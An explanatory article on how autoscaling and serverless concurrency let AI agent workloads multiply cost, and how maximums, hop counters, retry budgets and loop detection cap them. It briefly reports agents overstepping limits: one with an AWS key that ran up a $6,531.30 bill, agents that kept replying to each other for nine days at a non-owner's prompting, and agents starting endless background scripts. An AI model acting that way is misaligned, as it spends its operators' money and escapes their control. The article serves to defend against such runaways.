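# Autoscaling and serverless concurrency: how AI agent workloads outgrow their limits, and how to cap them

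## What autoscaling does and where an agent meets it

Autoscaling automatically adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, can run a fixed number and accept that a busy hour will overload them. Or it can use an autoscaler, a program that monitors a metric, often processor use, and starts or stops machines or copies of a program as that metric changes. Providers charge for what runs, so the autoscaler's decisions affect the bill.

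An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out by calling other software, called tools. The agent workload is all the computing done by the agent's own process, the services it calls and the jobs it starts. Its size is hard to predict because the model decides how many steps to take as it goes, so one question may take two tool calls and the next one forty.

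For example, when a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel has not arrived, the agent passes the message to a language model, looks up the order with a tool, checks the parcel's location with the carrier's tracking service, and replies. Some cases need more work, such as searching a year of invoices. For these, the agent starts a background job and reports back later.

### Pods, nodes and functions

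The shop runs its agent on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads programs over a group of machines (a cluster). The Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit that a user can create and manage. A pod usually holds one container, which is a program packaged with what it needs to run. Each pod runs a single instance of the agent, so to serve more customers the shop runs more identical pods, or replicas. The shop seldom creates them by hand, because a Kubernetes object called a Deployment keeps a given number of replicas running and replaces those that fail. A Job does the same for work that has an end, like the invoice search.

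Every pod runs on a node, which is usually a virtual machine. The pod's description can include a resource request, which specifies how much processor time and memory the pod needs. The Kubernetes scheduler uses this request to find a node with enough room.

The order lookup, by contrast, is a serverless function, which means the shop uploads the code and the provider runs it on its own machines. In Lambda, AWS's service for such functions, each request in progress occupies its own execution environment, and Lambda creates another when a request arrives and none is free. Concurrency is the number of requests in progress at once. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* calculates it as requests per second times average duration in seconds. A hundred lookups a second at half a second each produce a concurrency of 50, which requires 50 environments. If the order database slows down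 and each lookup takes five seconds, the same request rate requires 500 environments.

Cloud Run, a Google Cloud service, falls between the two. It runs containers, and each instance can handle several requests at once. Google Cloud adjusts the number of instances to match incoming requests and processor use, down to zero when there are no requests. It now markets Cloud Run for running agents, for example in *Run AI solutions on Cloud Run*. Providers also sell capacity for running the code that agents write. AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026. These are small virtual machines that start almost instantly and give each user or job a separate place to run user-supplied or AI-generated code. A support agent that writes a short script for every invoice search could start one such machine per script.

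### From a request to the bill

Suppose the agent normally runs as ten replicas, and the shop has set the horizontal pod autoscaler (HPA), the Kubernetes controller that adjusts the number of replicas, to keep average processor use at 60 percent of what the pods request. When a courier strike leads more customers to write in, average use climbs to 90 percent. The HPA checks its metric every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, and multiplies the number of replicas by the ratio of current use to the target, which here raises it from ten to fifteen.

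If each node has room for four of these pods, the shop had three nodes with space for twelve pods, so three of the new ones do not fit. A second controller, the cluster autoscaler, looks for pods that the scheduler cannot place and adds nodes for them. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* describes two versions. One, itself named Cluster Autoscaler, adds machines to preconfigured groups. These are typically sets of identical virtual machines whose number the provider adjusts, called managed instance groups on Google Cloud and Auto Scaling groups on AWS. The other, Karpenter, chooses individual machines to suit the waiting pods and launches them in under a minute, according to AWS's *Scale cluster compute with Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler*.

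The fourth node starts to cost money as soon as it runs. AWS bills its virtual machines by the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds. For serverless code, it bills Lambda functions by the millisecond and MicroVMs by the second, according to *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026). Perhaps two minutes have passed between the first complaint and the new charge, and no person made a decision in that time.

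The background jobs raise the bill more directly. When the agent creates a Job, the Job creates a pod, and if the pod doesn't fit on an existing node, the node autoscaler adds one. This happens without the HPA and without any metric rising first. Node autoscalers respond to the resources pods request, not the resources they use, so 200 invoice searches that each request as much as an agent pod would require 50 nodes even if most of them were waiting for a database. A shop could instead put the searches in a queue for a fixed program to work through, but the number of workers may then change with the queue's length. KEDA, an add-on that Kubernetes' *Autoscaling Workloads* recommends for this kind of case, scales on the number of messages waiting.

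The HPA also removes capacity more slowly than it adds it. By default, it scales up as soon as a reading calls for more replicas, but when scaling down it uses the highest replica count it has calculated in the past five minutes. Google's *Managing Load*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, explains that failing to scale up drops traffic, whereas failing to scale down wastes capacity for a while, so most autoscalers are biased towards scaling up. A burst just long enough to register in one reading can therefore leave the shop with extra replicas, and the nodes they run on, for five minutes or more.

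### Four kinds of limit

Someone who calls a workload "capped" may mean any of four limits. The limits apply to different quantities, and different parties enforce them. The last column gives example figures for the shop.

| Limit | What it counts | Who enforces it | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum setting | Replicas, machines or instances belonging to one object | The autoscaler for that object | 20 replicas of the agent |
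| Quota | Use of a resource across an account, project or region | The cloud provider | 100 virtual machines in the project |
| Rate limit | Requests in a period of time | The service that receives them, or a gateway in front of it | 50 order lookups a second |
| Spend cap | Money in a budget period | The provider's billing system | $2,000 a month for model calls |

The maximum setting is the most direct of these and also the narrowest, because it caps only the replicas in the agent's Deployment. Twenty replicas can still start Jobs and call the lookup function without limit.

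A quota applies more broadly, but the provider sets its size for its own reasons. Google Cloud says its quotas keep use fair among customers and prevent overload, and most of them are shared by all applications in a project. If the support agent uses up the project's quota of virtual machines, the shop's checkout cannot get one either. Similarly, all AWS functions in one account and region share a pool of 1,000 concurrent executions by default. The shop can reserve part of that pool for one function, but the reserved amount is also the most that function can use. Customers can ask for larger quotas, and Google Cloud can file the request automatically as use approaches the limit.

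Rate and concurrency are easy to confuse. Lambda limits both, and a function can reach the default limit of 10,000 requests a second before it reaches the concurrency limit. AWS gives the example of a function that takes 50 milliseconds and receives 20,000 requests a second. It needs 1,000 environments, which the account has, but Lambda accepts only half the requests. The opposite case, a low rate with high concurrency, matters more for an agent. Fifty lookups a second keep 3,000 environments busy if each one runs for a minute, so a rate limit caps the bill only if something else limits how long each lookup runs. Google Cloud adds to the confusion by listing rate limits under quotas.

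The spend cap is the only limit based on cost. It pauses a service, with some delay, once estimated costs pass a set amount. Google Cloud's version covers only four services, according to *Manage spend cap budgets*. The more familiar budget alert sends an email and leaves everything running. Google Cloud says that traditional cost tools typically alert managers without enforcing anything.

### Three roles for one agent

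So far the agent has been the program that the autoscaler copies. It can also be a client whose calls make other systems scale, or an operator with permission to change the scaling settings. The support agent may well play all three roles in the same afternoon, and a limit that restrains it in one role can be useless in another.

When the agent is the program being scaled, a bug can make the autoscaler keep adding copies of it. Google describes a faulty release that makes the server use processor time without doing any work. The autoscaler enlarges the job "again and again until all available quota is wasted". Every new copy has the same bug, so the average that the autoscaler reads never falls. Setting a maximum on the agent's own Deployment stops this, as does running the agent without an autoscaler. Mitchell (2026), in *Google unveils Cloud Run instances for always-on AI agents*, reports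 a preview product that keeps a single instance running for up to seven days and never adds a second. That suits an agent with one user better than one that serves a shop's thousands of customers.

The agent can overload the services it calls while its own replica count stays at ten. The overload appears in the lookup function or the invoice database, possibly on another team's graphs. A request's fan-out is the number of further requests or jobs it starts, and retries add to it. In a case Google documented, which involved no AI, the servers of the phone game Pokémon GO slowed down under far more traffic than anyone had forecast. The app on players' phones retried failed requests, once immediately and then at constant intervals. Bursts of quick errors synchronized the retries, which reached 20 times the previous worldwide peak. Google's engineers couldn't cap the number of phones, so they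 limited the rate of traffic that the load balancers in front of the game would accept. This allowed Niantic, the game's developer, to recover, and Niantic then changed the app to wait for longer and more random intervals between retries. Likewise, the limit that protects the lookup function from the support agent has to be on the lookup function or in front of it.

An agent with the right credentials can act as an operator even without a bug or a surge. It can rent machines that no autoscaler manages or raise its own maximum from 20 to 2,000, so who can edit a limit matters more than how large the limit is. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent with an AWS key that left the person running it with a bill of $6,531.30. Few companies would deliberately give a support agent this kind of access, but it can get it as a side effect of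 how it is hosted. An agent on Cloud Run can have its own identity for calling Google Cloud services, and that identity's permissions determine whether the agent is an operator.

### A busy day and a faulty loop

The HPA compares a chosen metric, such as processor use or queue length, with a target, and doesn't account for what caused the reading. A thousand customers asking about lost parcels can produce the same reading as one ticket that the agent answers, reopens and answers again all night, and the autoscaler treats both as demand to serve.

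The software engineer Jones (2019) compares autoscaling with a fixed set of machines in *Auto scaling changes performance bugs from an outage into a cost problem*. On fixed machines, a slow new release immediately raises response times or takes the service down, and somebody investigates. Good autoscaling adds capacity until customers notice nothing, so the bug shows up only in the bill, and billing data typically arrives about a day late. Jones admits to having introduced such bugs more than once, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars, but still considers autoscaling an improvement over fixed capacity. That seems right for a business with real customers, though it then needs another way to detect slow releases.

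Attackers have known for some time that they can exploit this weakness to make a service expensive without taking it down. Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* that such traffic can pass for an unusually heavy spike of legitimate use. In one known variant, the attacker sends a burst just long enough to trigger new replicas, pauses while they keep running, and then repeats the cycle, exploiting the autoscaler's slow scale-down. On a test cluster, the researchers found that an attack could quadruple traffic intensity and cut efficiency by a factor of 3.6, depending on the workload and billing rules. Their trial countermeasure makes scaling decisions partly random. Under ordinary traffic, it reduced per-minute charges to about 90 percent of the standard autoscaler's and dropped very few requests, but it does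 not distinguish good demand from bad. An agent that starts every ten minutes, makes a burst of failing tool calls and stops would produce much the same pattern without an attacker.

Sometimes the added capacity makes the fault worse. In Google's example, a dependency stops responding, and requests pile up on the servers and never finish. If the carrier's tracking service hangs, the support agent's requests hang with it and hold on to their resources. The autoscaler then adds replicas, which send the tracking service still more calls and may keep it from recovering. Google advises servers to terminate requests that take too long and clients to cancel those they no longer need, which removes some of the useless work before any metric can register it. Deadlines would not stop a loop of quick, successful but pointless requests, because each request would finish in time.

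So a person has to make that judgment beforehand by setting a maximum, based on the most capacity the shop would willingly pay for on its busiest day of legitimate traffic. Google recommends a minimum and a maximum for every autoscaler, along with a kill switch that on-call engineers know how to use. If the maximum is too low, legitimate requests can fail. When a Cloud Run service reaches its maximum, new requests wait for up to ten seconds or 3.5 times the average startup time, whichever is longer. If no instance becomes free in that time, they fail with error 429, "too many requests". On the day of the courier strike, some of those requests would come from customers with lost parcels.

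## Working out how far a small change or a loop can multiply demand

Before the shop sets a maximum, it can estimate how much capacity it needs on its busiest day and how much a fault could use. For each estimate, it multiplies four numbers: how often work is triggered, how many jobs each trigger creates, how many times the system attempts each job, and how long each attempt lasts. A change to the agent can raise the last three even if the number of customers stays the same.

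### Seconds per request

The simplest case needs only the formula for concurrency, which is requests per second times seconds per request. Suppose the order lookup receives 50 requests a second and answers each in 0.2 seconds, which takes 10 Lambda environments. A developer then adds a 12-second language model call to explain late deliveries in plain words. Each request now takes 12.2 seconds, so the same traffic needs 50 × 12.2 = 610 environments. On Cloud Run, the shop divides the concurrency by the number of requests that one instance handles at once. At 20 requests per instance, the change increases the number of instances needed from one to 31.

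A 12-second model call is long but plausible. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured 3,549 steps of customer-service agents, each step being one model call and the work around it. The agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the model and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. The wait was roughly one second plus about 19 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. At that rate, a 12-second call produces about 570 tokens, compared with about 100 for the typical answer in the study. Instructing the model to give reasons before answering could lengthen an answer by that much.

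Nearly all of the added time is spent waiting, so the effect depends on what the autoscaler measures. An HPA that targets processor use would hardly scale up, and customers would notice slow replies. On Lambda, the shop would pay for 600 more environments because waiting requests count like any others.

Some platforms keep an environment even after the request ends. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, reserves a small virtual machine for each conversation until the client closes the session or 15 minutes pass without activity. In Sreenivasa's benchmark, the average conversation lasted 33 seconds, so one left open would hold its machine for 933 seconds, 28 times as long. If one customer a second starts a conversation, the shop holds 33 environments if its client closes each session when the conversation ends, and 933 if it doesn't. AWS does not charge for processor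 time while the environments are idle, but they still take up memory and count toward the account's session quota.

The formula uses an average duration, which a few very slow requests can dominate. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in 100 milliseconds, which occupies 100 threads. Then 5 percent of requests start to hang until their 100-second deadline. Those 50 requests a second need 5,000 threads, and the healthy ones still need 95. The service has only 1,000 threads, so it fails about 80 percent of all requests. An autoscaled service with no maximum would instead start growing toward about 50 times its usual size, while the median response time stayed at 100 milliseconds. A separate calculation for requests that run to their deadline is therefore worthwhile.

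### Jobs that start further jobs

The agent's background jobs can also multiply demand by starting further jobs. An invoice search may turn up a credit note and start a second search for it, which may start a third. Let m be the average number of further jobs that one job starts. A trigger starts one job, which starts m more on average, which start m² more, and so on. The total is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1. The last column of the table assumes two triggers a minute and two minutes per search.

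| m | Jobs per trigger | Searches running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 400 |

The total climbs steeply as m approaches 1. If a new instruction makes one search in ten start an extra search, m rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the computing doubles. The shop can calculate m from its logs as the share of jobs that other jobs started, over a period in which every chain has finished. If other jobs started 600 out of 1,000 jobs, m is 0.6 and each trigger produces an average of 2.5 jobs.

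If every job starts exactly one more, the work never ends but doesn't grow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone other than the agents' owner got two agents to reply to each other. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, few enough that the owner might never have noticed them on a bill. The agents also responded to routine requests by starting background scripts with no end condition.

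When m is above 1, each generation of jobs is larger than the one before. At m = 1.2 and two minutes per search, a single trigger leads to about 38 searches running at once after 40 minutes and about 1,470 after 80.

Developers ship loops with no limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program they wrote to search the source code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops. It flagged 74 cases, and a manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects, less than one percent of the total. However, the program finds only loops that are visible in the structure of the code, so it cannot detect an agent that simply makes no progress on its task. The common agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of turns, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave it out or put it where it does not cover the loop.

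In one of the confirmed cases, from a project called Bisheng, the code keeps calling the model as long as its replies include a web search request. Each round adds to the conversation, and the code resends all of it, so each round sends more tokens than the last. If a round adds 500 tokens, ten rounds send 27,500 tokens in total and a hundred send about 2.5 million. This growth would hardly show in response times, since longer inputs did not lengthen the wait in Sreenivasa's measurements, which covered inputs of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

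### Attempts per job

Retries multiply across layers. In Google's example, a web page's script calls a frontend, the frontend calls a backend, and the backend calls a database that is too busy to answer. Each of the three callers tries once and then retries three times, so one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to the database. An agent adds a layer of retries that isn't in any retry setting, since a model that gets an error from a tool may call the tool again. If the model called the tool four times, the database could receive 256 attempts.

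Retries can also make an overload grow even when new traffic is steady. Suppose a backend can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so it rejects 200, then 300 the second after that. Cutting new traffic to 9,000 requests a second may not end the overload, because if rejecting requests uses enough of the backend's resources, the retries alone can keep it busy.

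With all four factors in place, the number of searches running at once is

triggers per second × jobs per trigger × attempts per job × seconds per attempt.

On a normal day, the shop gets one trigger every 30 seconds, with 2.5 jobs per trigger, hardly any retries and 120 seconds per search, so it needs 10 pods. On a bad day, a new prompt has raised m from 0.6 to 0.9, and a failing database makes every search take four attempts. The shop then needs 160 pods, or 40 nodes at four pods each. The 160 is a rough estimate, because a search that fails quickly releases its pod sooner and may start no further searches. It is still accurate enough to show that a maximum of 30 pods would not affect the normal day and would prevent most of the extra pods on the bad day.

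### How Lambda detects a loop

When a loop runs entirely through one provider's services, the provider can count the rounds. AWS does this for Lambda with a feature called recursive loop detection, which AWS (2023) introduced in July 2023. It is meant for mistakes such as a function that takes orders from a queue and, because of a wrong setting, writes the processed orders back to the same queue. Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, explain the mechanism, which works as follows:

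1. A message arrives in the queue and triggers the function. AWS attaches a trace header to it, a line of metadata that travels with the message.
2. When the function's code sends a message on, the AWS SDK, the library through which programs call AWS services, passes the header along and raises a count in it. The entry reads, for example, "43e12f0f:5", where the first part identifies the function and the 5 is the number of times this event has invoked it.
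3. The new message triggers the function again, and Lambda checks the count.
4. After about 16 invocations in one chain, Lambda refuses the next one and returns an error. The function's other triggers keep working.

If the refused message came from Amazon SQS, AWS's message queue service, SQS keeps redelivering it, and Lambda keeps refusing it, until it reaches the number of deliveries that the shop allows. If the shop has set up a dead-letter queue, a separate queue for messages that no program could process, SQS then moves the message there. When a function takes messages in batches, Lambda goes by the highest count in the batch and drops the whole batch if that count is too high, so one looping order can hold up others that have nothing wrong with them.

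The detection covers SQS, the notification service SNS, custom event buses in EventBridge, and functions that invoke one another. AWS (2024) added the file store S3 in October 2024. Detection is on by default at no charge, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions in August 2026. The function must also use a recent enough SDK, which for Python means boto3 1.24.46 or later.

A loop that passes through any other service escapes detection. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* gives its database DynamoDB as an example. If the support agent's function writes a status to a DynamoDB table and every change to the table triggers the function, this feature won't stop the loop. A loop through the agent's own pod may also go undetected. AWS's *RecursionDetection.h*, part of the SDK for C++, adds the trace header only if it finds the name of a Lambda function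 in its environment. A message that goes from Lambda to an agent on Kubernetes and back would therefore probably lose its count, unless the agent's code copies the header.

When Lambda stops a loop, its email and the notice on the account's health dashboard can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and Lambda sends at most one such email per function per day. The delay matters because Lambda stops each chain but doesn't stop new triggers from running the function, and each trigger starts another chain of about 16 invocations. At 50 triggers a second, the faulty function runs 800 times a second instead of 50, which adds more than nine million invocations over 3.5 hours. The RecursiveInvocationsDropped metric goes up immediately, and Ngai and Murari, in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*, recommend an alarm that goes off when it exceeds zero.

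Each function can be set to Terminate, the default, which stops loops as described, or to Allow, which permits them for teams that use recursion on purpose. Allow also turns off the metric, so an alarm on it will never go off for that function, and the team needs another alarm on invocations or concurrency.

### Depth and breadth

The count measures the length of a chain, and a chain can branch. If the function sends two messages each time it runs, each message carries its own copy of the count, so the number of invocations should double at every level, from 1 at the first to 32,768 at the sixteenth. That makes 65,535 invocations before Lambda refuses any. With three messages per run, the total is about 21.5 million. A concurrency limit slows this down but doesn't reduce the total. At one second per invocation and 1,000 running at once, the 65,535 invocations would take just over a minute.

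Engineers of internet telephony ran into the same problem. In the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls, a server can forward one request to several destinations, and each request has a hop limit, normally 70. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes two servers on which every address forwards to two addresses on the other server. One call then causes 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, more than two billion trillion. Engineers tried this at a test event with the hop limit set to 20. They let it run for several hours, but at the rate they saw, it would have taken almost ten days to finish. Some servers crashed, restarted and began forwarding requests again.

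Checking for loops helped only partly. If each server had refused requests that had already passed through it in the same form, the example would have ended after 14 messages. But an attacker with ten addresses, each forwarding to all ten, could still cause about 9.9 million requests, because most paths through the addresses are long before they repeat. Sparks and colleagues therefore added an allowance, normally 60, which a server divides among the copies it forwards. When a copy finishes, its share becomes available to others. This limits how many copies are active at once, but the total can still become very large over time.

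They considered an allowance that copies never return, which would have capped the total as well, but rejected it because it might have broken existing phone systems. A shop that writes its own tools doesn't have that constraint, so it could give each customer's ticket an allowance of 60 jobs. Each job would subtract one for itself and divide the rest among the jobs it starts, so the chain would end after at most 60 jobs, whatever its shape.

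### Counters, budgets and keys

A hop counter is still worth having because it takes few resources and ends simple loops early. The shop gives each ticket an identifier and a count of zero. Every tool call and job passes both on, adding one to the count, and every tool refuses requests whose count is above a limit. If each job starts two more, a limit of five levels allows 31 jobs, while a limit of sixteen allows 65,535. Too low a limit would cut off legitimate work. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls should handle the counter, since a model may leave a number out when it writes a request. Sparks and colleagues warn of the same weakness in gateways between phone networks, where neither the hop limit nor loop detection can work if a gateway drops a request's history.

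AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises picking the best layer for retries, which avoids the 4 × 4 × 4 multiplication. Google also suggests a retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute in each process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. AWS has built something similar into its SDKs. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, each client starts with 500 tokens, which are unrelated to a model's tokens. A retry after a network or server error uses 14 tokens and a retry after throttling uses 5, while successful requests return some. When the tokens run out, the SDK reports the error without retrying. These amounts became the default on November 10, 2026, as AWS announced, though not every SDK has them yet. Until then, the SDKs for Python and Java, among others, had no standard retry budget by default.

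These budgets are weaker for an agent because each client usually has its own, so the number of retries they allow grows with the number of replicas. A full budget allows 35 retries after server errors, so ten replicas can make 350 and two hundred can make 7,000. The SDK also never holds back a first attempt, and when the model decides to call a failed tool again, the SDK treats the call as a new request. The shop therefore has to count those repeats itself, in the program that runs the tools.

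Deadlines limit the last factor in the calculation, the seconds per attempt. Google recommends setting one deadline at the start and passing on the remaining time. If the first server allows 30 seconds and uses 7, the next has 23, so servers later in the chain don't start work after the original caller has stopped waiting. A deadline that is too short makes the most demanding requests fail every time, and for an agent those may be the ones with long answers.

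An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognize a repeat and return the first result without doing the work again. For the invoice search, the key could combine the ticket number and the customer number. The wording of the search would make a poor key, because a model that tries again often phrases the request a little differently, and the receiver would treat it as new work. With a good key, a loop that keeps ordering the same search causes many small requests but only one search. The key also prevents a refund from going out twice, which a spending limit would not catch.

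Messages that keep failing belong in a dead-letter queue. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* recommends an alarm for any message that lands there, since it means there is a bug to fix. It also warns that this alarm comes too late to be the only one. The dead-letter queue must not trigger the function that failed, or the messages will loop.

### When a throttle turns into a backlog

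Limiting how fast workers take messages from a queue does not stop messages from arriving. Suppose a loop adds 50 invoice searches a second and the invoice database accepts only 5. The queue grows by 45 messages a second and holds 162,000 after an hour. An autoscaler that sets the number of workers by queue length responds by adding workers. The database refuses most of their requests too, and the failed messages return to the queue, which stays long enough for the autoscaler to add still more workers. The throttle protects the database, but the shop pays for machines whose requests mostly fail.

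Even after someone fixes the loop, the backlog of 162,000 messages takes another nine hours to clear at 5 a second. Amazon calculates that if a customer sends messages for 30 minutes at ten times the rate the workers can process them, the queue needs 300 minutes to clear. Raising the limit to catch up sooner makes the autoscaler process the loop's leftover messages at full speed.

The small change from the start of this section can also cause a backlog. When a worker takes a message from SQS, the queue hides the message for a set time, then offers it to another worker in case the first one crashed. If the shop set that time to ten seconds when a job took 0.2 seconds, the new 12-second model call exceeds it every time. A second worker starts on a message that the first has nearly finished, and if the work slows further, a third starts on it too. Amazon says an overloaded service in this state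 will "essentially fork-bomb itself" (a fork bomb is a program that endlessly starts copies of itself). Amazon's own systems either stop work when the time runs out or repeatedly signal to the queue that they are still working.

Many of Amazon's systems prevent backlogs by refusing new messages at the source once the queue gets too long. In the shop's case, this would make the loop's own requests fail. Other Amazon systems drop messages that are too old to matter. For retail orders, Amazon prefers to accept everything and let the queue grow, and the shop may want to do the same with customers' complaints. It can accept every complaint and still refuse excess jobs from the agent if the two go into separate queues, each with its own maximum number of workers. After a loop, the shop should delete the loop's messages before it raises any limit. To tell them from real messages, it needs the ticket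 identifier that travels with the hop counter.

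## Capping the number of pods

Kubernetes requires every horizontal pod autoscaler (HPA) to have a maximum number of replicas, set in a field called maxReplicas. In the type definition in *KEP-853* (2019), the Kubernetes design document for the HPA's growth settings, the minimum is optional but the maximum is required. The field is a 32-bit integer, so its type alone would allow two billion replicas, and a team in a hurry can meet the requirement by entering 1,000. Whether that maximum protects the shop depends on how quickly a fault can push the replica count up to it and how long the extra replicas stay. Both depend on how the HPA calculates the number of replicas.

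### How the HPA arrives at a number

In each 15-second check, the HPA does the following for each Deployment it scales:

1. It reads the metric, such as average processor use.
2. It calculates current replicas × measured value ÷ target value, rounded up. If the measured value is within 10 percent of the target, it leaves the number alone.
3. If it has several metrics, it repeats the calculation for each and keeps the largest result.
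4. It limits the change to what the growth settings allow, keeps the result between minReplicas and maxReplicas, and writes it to the Deployment.

The tolerance keeps small fluctuations from changing the number of pods (Kubernetes, 2025). With the support agent's target of 60 percent, the HPA ignores any reading between 54 and 66. At 67 percent, it increases ten pods to twelve, because the calculated number, 11.17, is rounded up. The 10 percent tolerance used to apply to the whole cluster, but Kubernetes' *KEP-4951* (2024) introduced a separate setting for each HPA, which has been on by default since v1.35. A runaway soon exceeds any tolerance the shop could sensibly choose.

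The HPA uses the largest replica count that any of its metrics produces, so adding a second metric can't lower the count. If processor use gives 6 replicas and the queue gives 80, the HPA scales to 80. When the HPA can't read one of its metrics, it can still scale up based on the others, but it won't scale down. A broken metrics service can therefore keep a hundred idle replicas running until somebody repairs it.

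Growth slows a little while new pods are starting. Suppose ten pods run at 120 percent, twice their target, and the HPA starts ten more. Fifteen seconds later the new pods aren't ready, so the HPA counts their usage as zero. The average over all twenty is 60 percent, so the HPA adds no more pods. If customers caused the load, it soon spreads over the twenty pods at about 60 percent each, and growth stops. If a fault makes every pod run at 120 percent, the average returns to 120 percent as soon as the new pods are ready, and the HPA doubles the number again.

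### From one pod to a hundred in 90 seconds

By default, the HPA can double the number of replicas or add four every 15 seconds, whichever is more. The table shows the fastest growth this allows from a single pod when the metric stays far above its target. The last column uses settings from KEP-853 for an application that has to scale up as fast as possible. These settings allow the number of replicas to grow up to tenfold every minute.

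| Seconds | Default, maximum 100 | Default, very high maximum | KEP-853's fast settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 75 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| 105 | 100 | 320 | 100 |
| 120 | 100 | 640 | 100 |
| 135 | 100 | 1,280 | 1,000 |

So the default passes a thousand replicas at about the same time as the settings the designers offered for emergencies. They had proposed a slower default, doubling once a minute, which would take more than five minutes to reach 100 replicas, but the current documentation gives an interval of 15 seconds. Real clusters scale more slowly than the table shows because pods take time to start and new machines take longer. Even so, someone who gets an alert after two minutes should expect to find the HPA at its maximum.

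### Why the number falls slowly

Once the five-minute window for scaling down has passed, the HPA may remove every surplus replica at once. A background task that needs 100 pods for one minute in every five keeps all 100 running continuously, though they are idle 80 percent of the time, because each burst arrives before the window from the last one has passed.

Teams can make scaling down even slower, and they may have reason to with agents, since removing a pod can interrupt a long conversation. One example in KEP-853 combines the fast growth in the last column with the removal of one pod every ten minutes. With those settings, an HPA can go from 1 to 1,000 replicas in a little over two minutes, but takes almost seven days to return to 1. Usage over that week would total about 83,000 pod-hours. The HPA can also disable scaling down entirely, in which case a Deployment keeps its highest replica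 count until someone intervenes.

Since version 1.37, released in August 2026, Kubernetes has let the HPA remove a workload's last replica by default. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) lists this among 23 features moving to beta. The HPA needs a metric that exists without any pods, such as queue length, so that it can start the workload again when messages arrive. If a person set the Deployment to zero, the HPA stays paused, but if the HPA did it, the next looping message starts the workload again. The ScaledToZero condition in the HPA's status shows which case applies, and anyone who thinks they have just switched off an agent should check it.

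### When more replicas don't lower the reading

The formula assumes that a fixed load spreads over the replicas, so that doubling the replicas halves the reading. If adding replicas doesn't lower the reading, the HPA repeats the same multiplication every 15 seconds until it reaches the maximum. With a reading stuck at 90 percent, a target of 60 percent and a maximum of 100 replicas, ten replicas become 15, 23, 35, 53, 80 and then 100 in a minute and a half. Even with a reading stuck at 67 percent, barely outside the tolerance, the HPA reaches the maximum in four and a half minutes if new pods start quickly.

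For an agent workload, queue length is the metric most likely to stay high after the autoscaler adds pods. The invoice workers may add more searches to their own queue, or a slow database may keep extra workers from shortening it.

The HPA can scale on a queue metric in two ways, which behave very differently when the queue is stuck. With AverageValue, it divides the queue's length by the target for each replica. KEDA's *ScaledObject specification* gives the example of 20 messages and a target of 5, which makes 4 replicas however many are already running. With Value, the HPA multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of the reading to the target. KEDA's example for this is the average time that messages wait. If the target is 5 milliseconds, the reading is 20 and 3 replicas are running, the HPA goes to 3 × 20/5 = 12. If the wait is still 20 milliseconds at the next reading, it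 calculates 48.

It is easy to choose the wrong target type. Kubernetes (2026) illustrates scaling to zero with a queue worker that has a target of 30 waiting tasks and a maximum of 10 replicas. It describes this as one replica for each 30 tasks, but the example uses Value, so by the formula in the documentation the description is right only while one replica is running. If the queue stays at 60 tasks, the HPA goes from 1 replica to 2, 4, 8 and then the maximum of 10, whereas with AverageValue it would stop at 2.

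AverageValue is safe only as long as the queue itself doesn't grow. Suppose each worker finishes ten messages a minute and each message leads to 1.2 new ones, so every worker removes ten messages a minute and adds twelve. With the number of workers fixed at ten, a queue of 50 grows to 250 in ten minutes. If an HPA instead keeps one worker for every five messages, the workers it adds create more messages, which lead it to add more workers. The queue then grows by 40 percent a minute, even if the HPA adjusts only once a minute. After ten minutes the queue holds over 1,400 messages and the HPA requests almost 300 workers. A maximum of 20 workers would limit the growth to 40 messages a minute, but ending the loop requires a hop counter or a limit on the number of jobs for each ticket.

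### KEDA's default of 100

Many teams that scale on queues use KEDA. It has been a graduated project of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, since August 2023. An August 2026 article in Cloud Native Now promotes it specifically for agent workloads. The team describes its Deployment and queue in a ScaledObject, and KEDA creates an ordinary HPA from it. KEDA itself handles only scaling to and from zero, and checks the queue every 30 seconds by default. The HPA's rules govern scaling above one replica.

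If a ScaledObject doesn't set a maximum number of pods, KEDA sets it to 100, which may be several times what the workload ever needs. Anyone checking whether an agent is capped should read the HPA that KEDA created, because the default doesn't appear in the team's own files. KEDA's default metric type is AverageValue.

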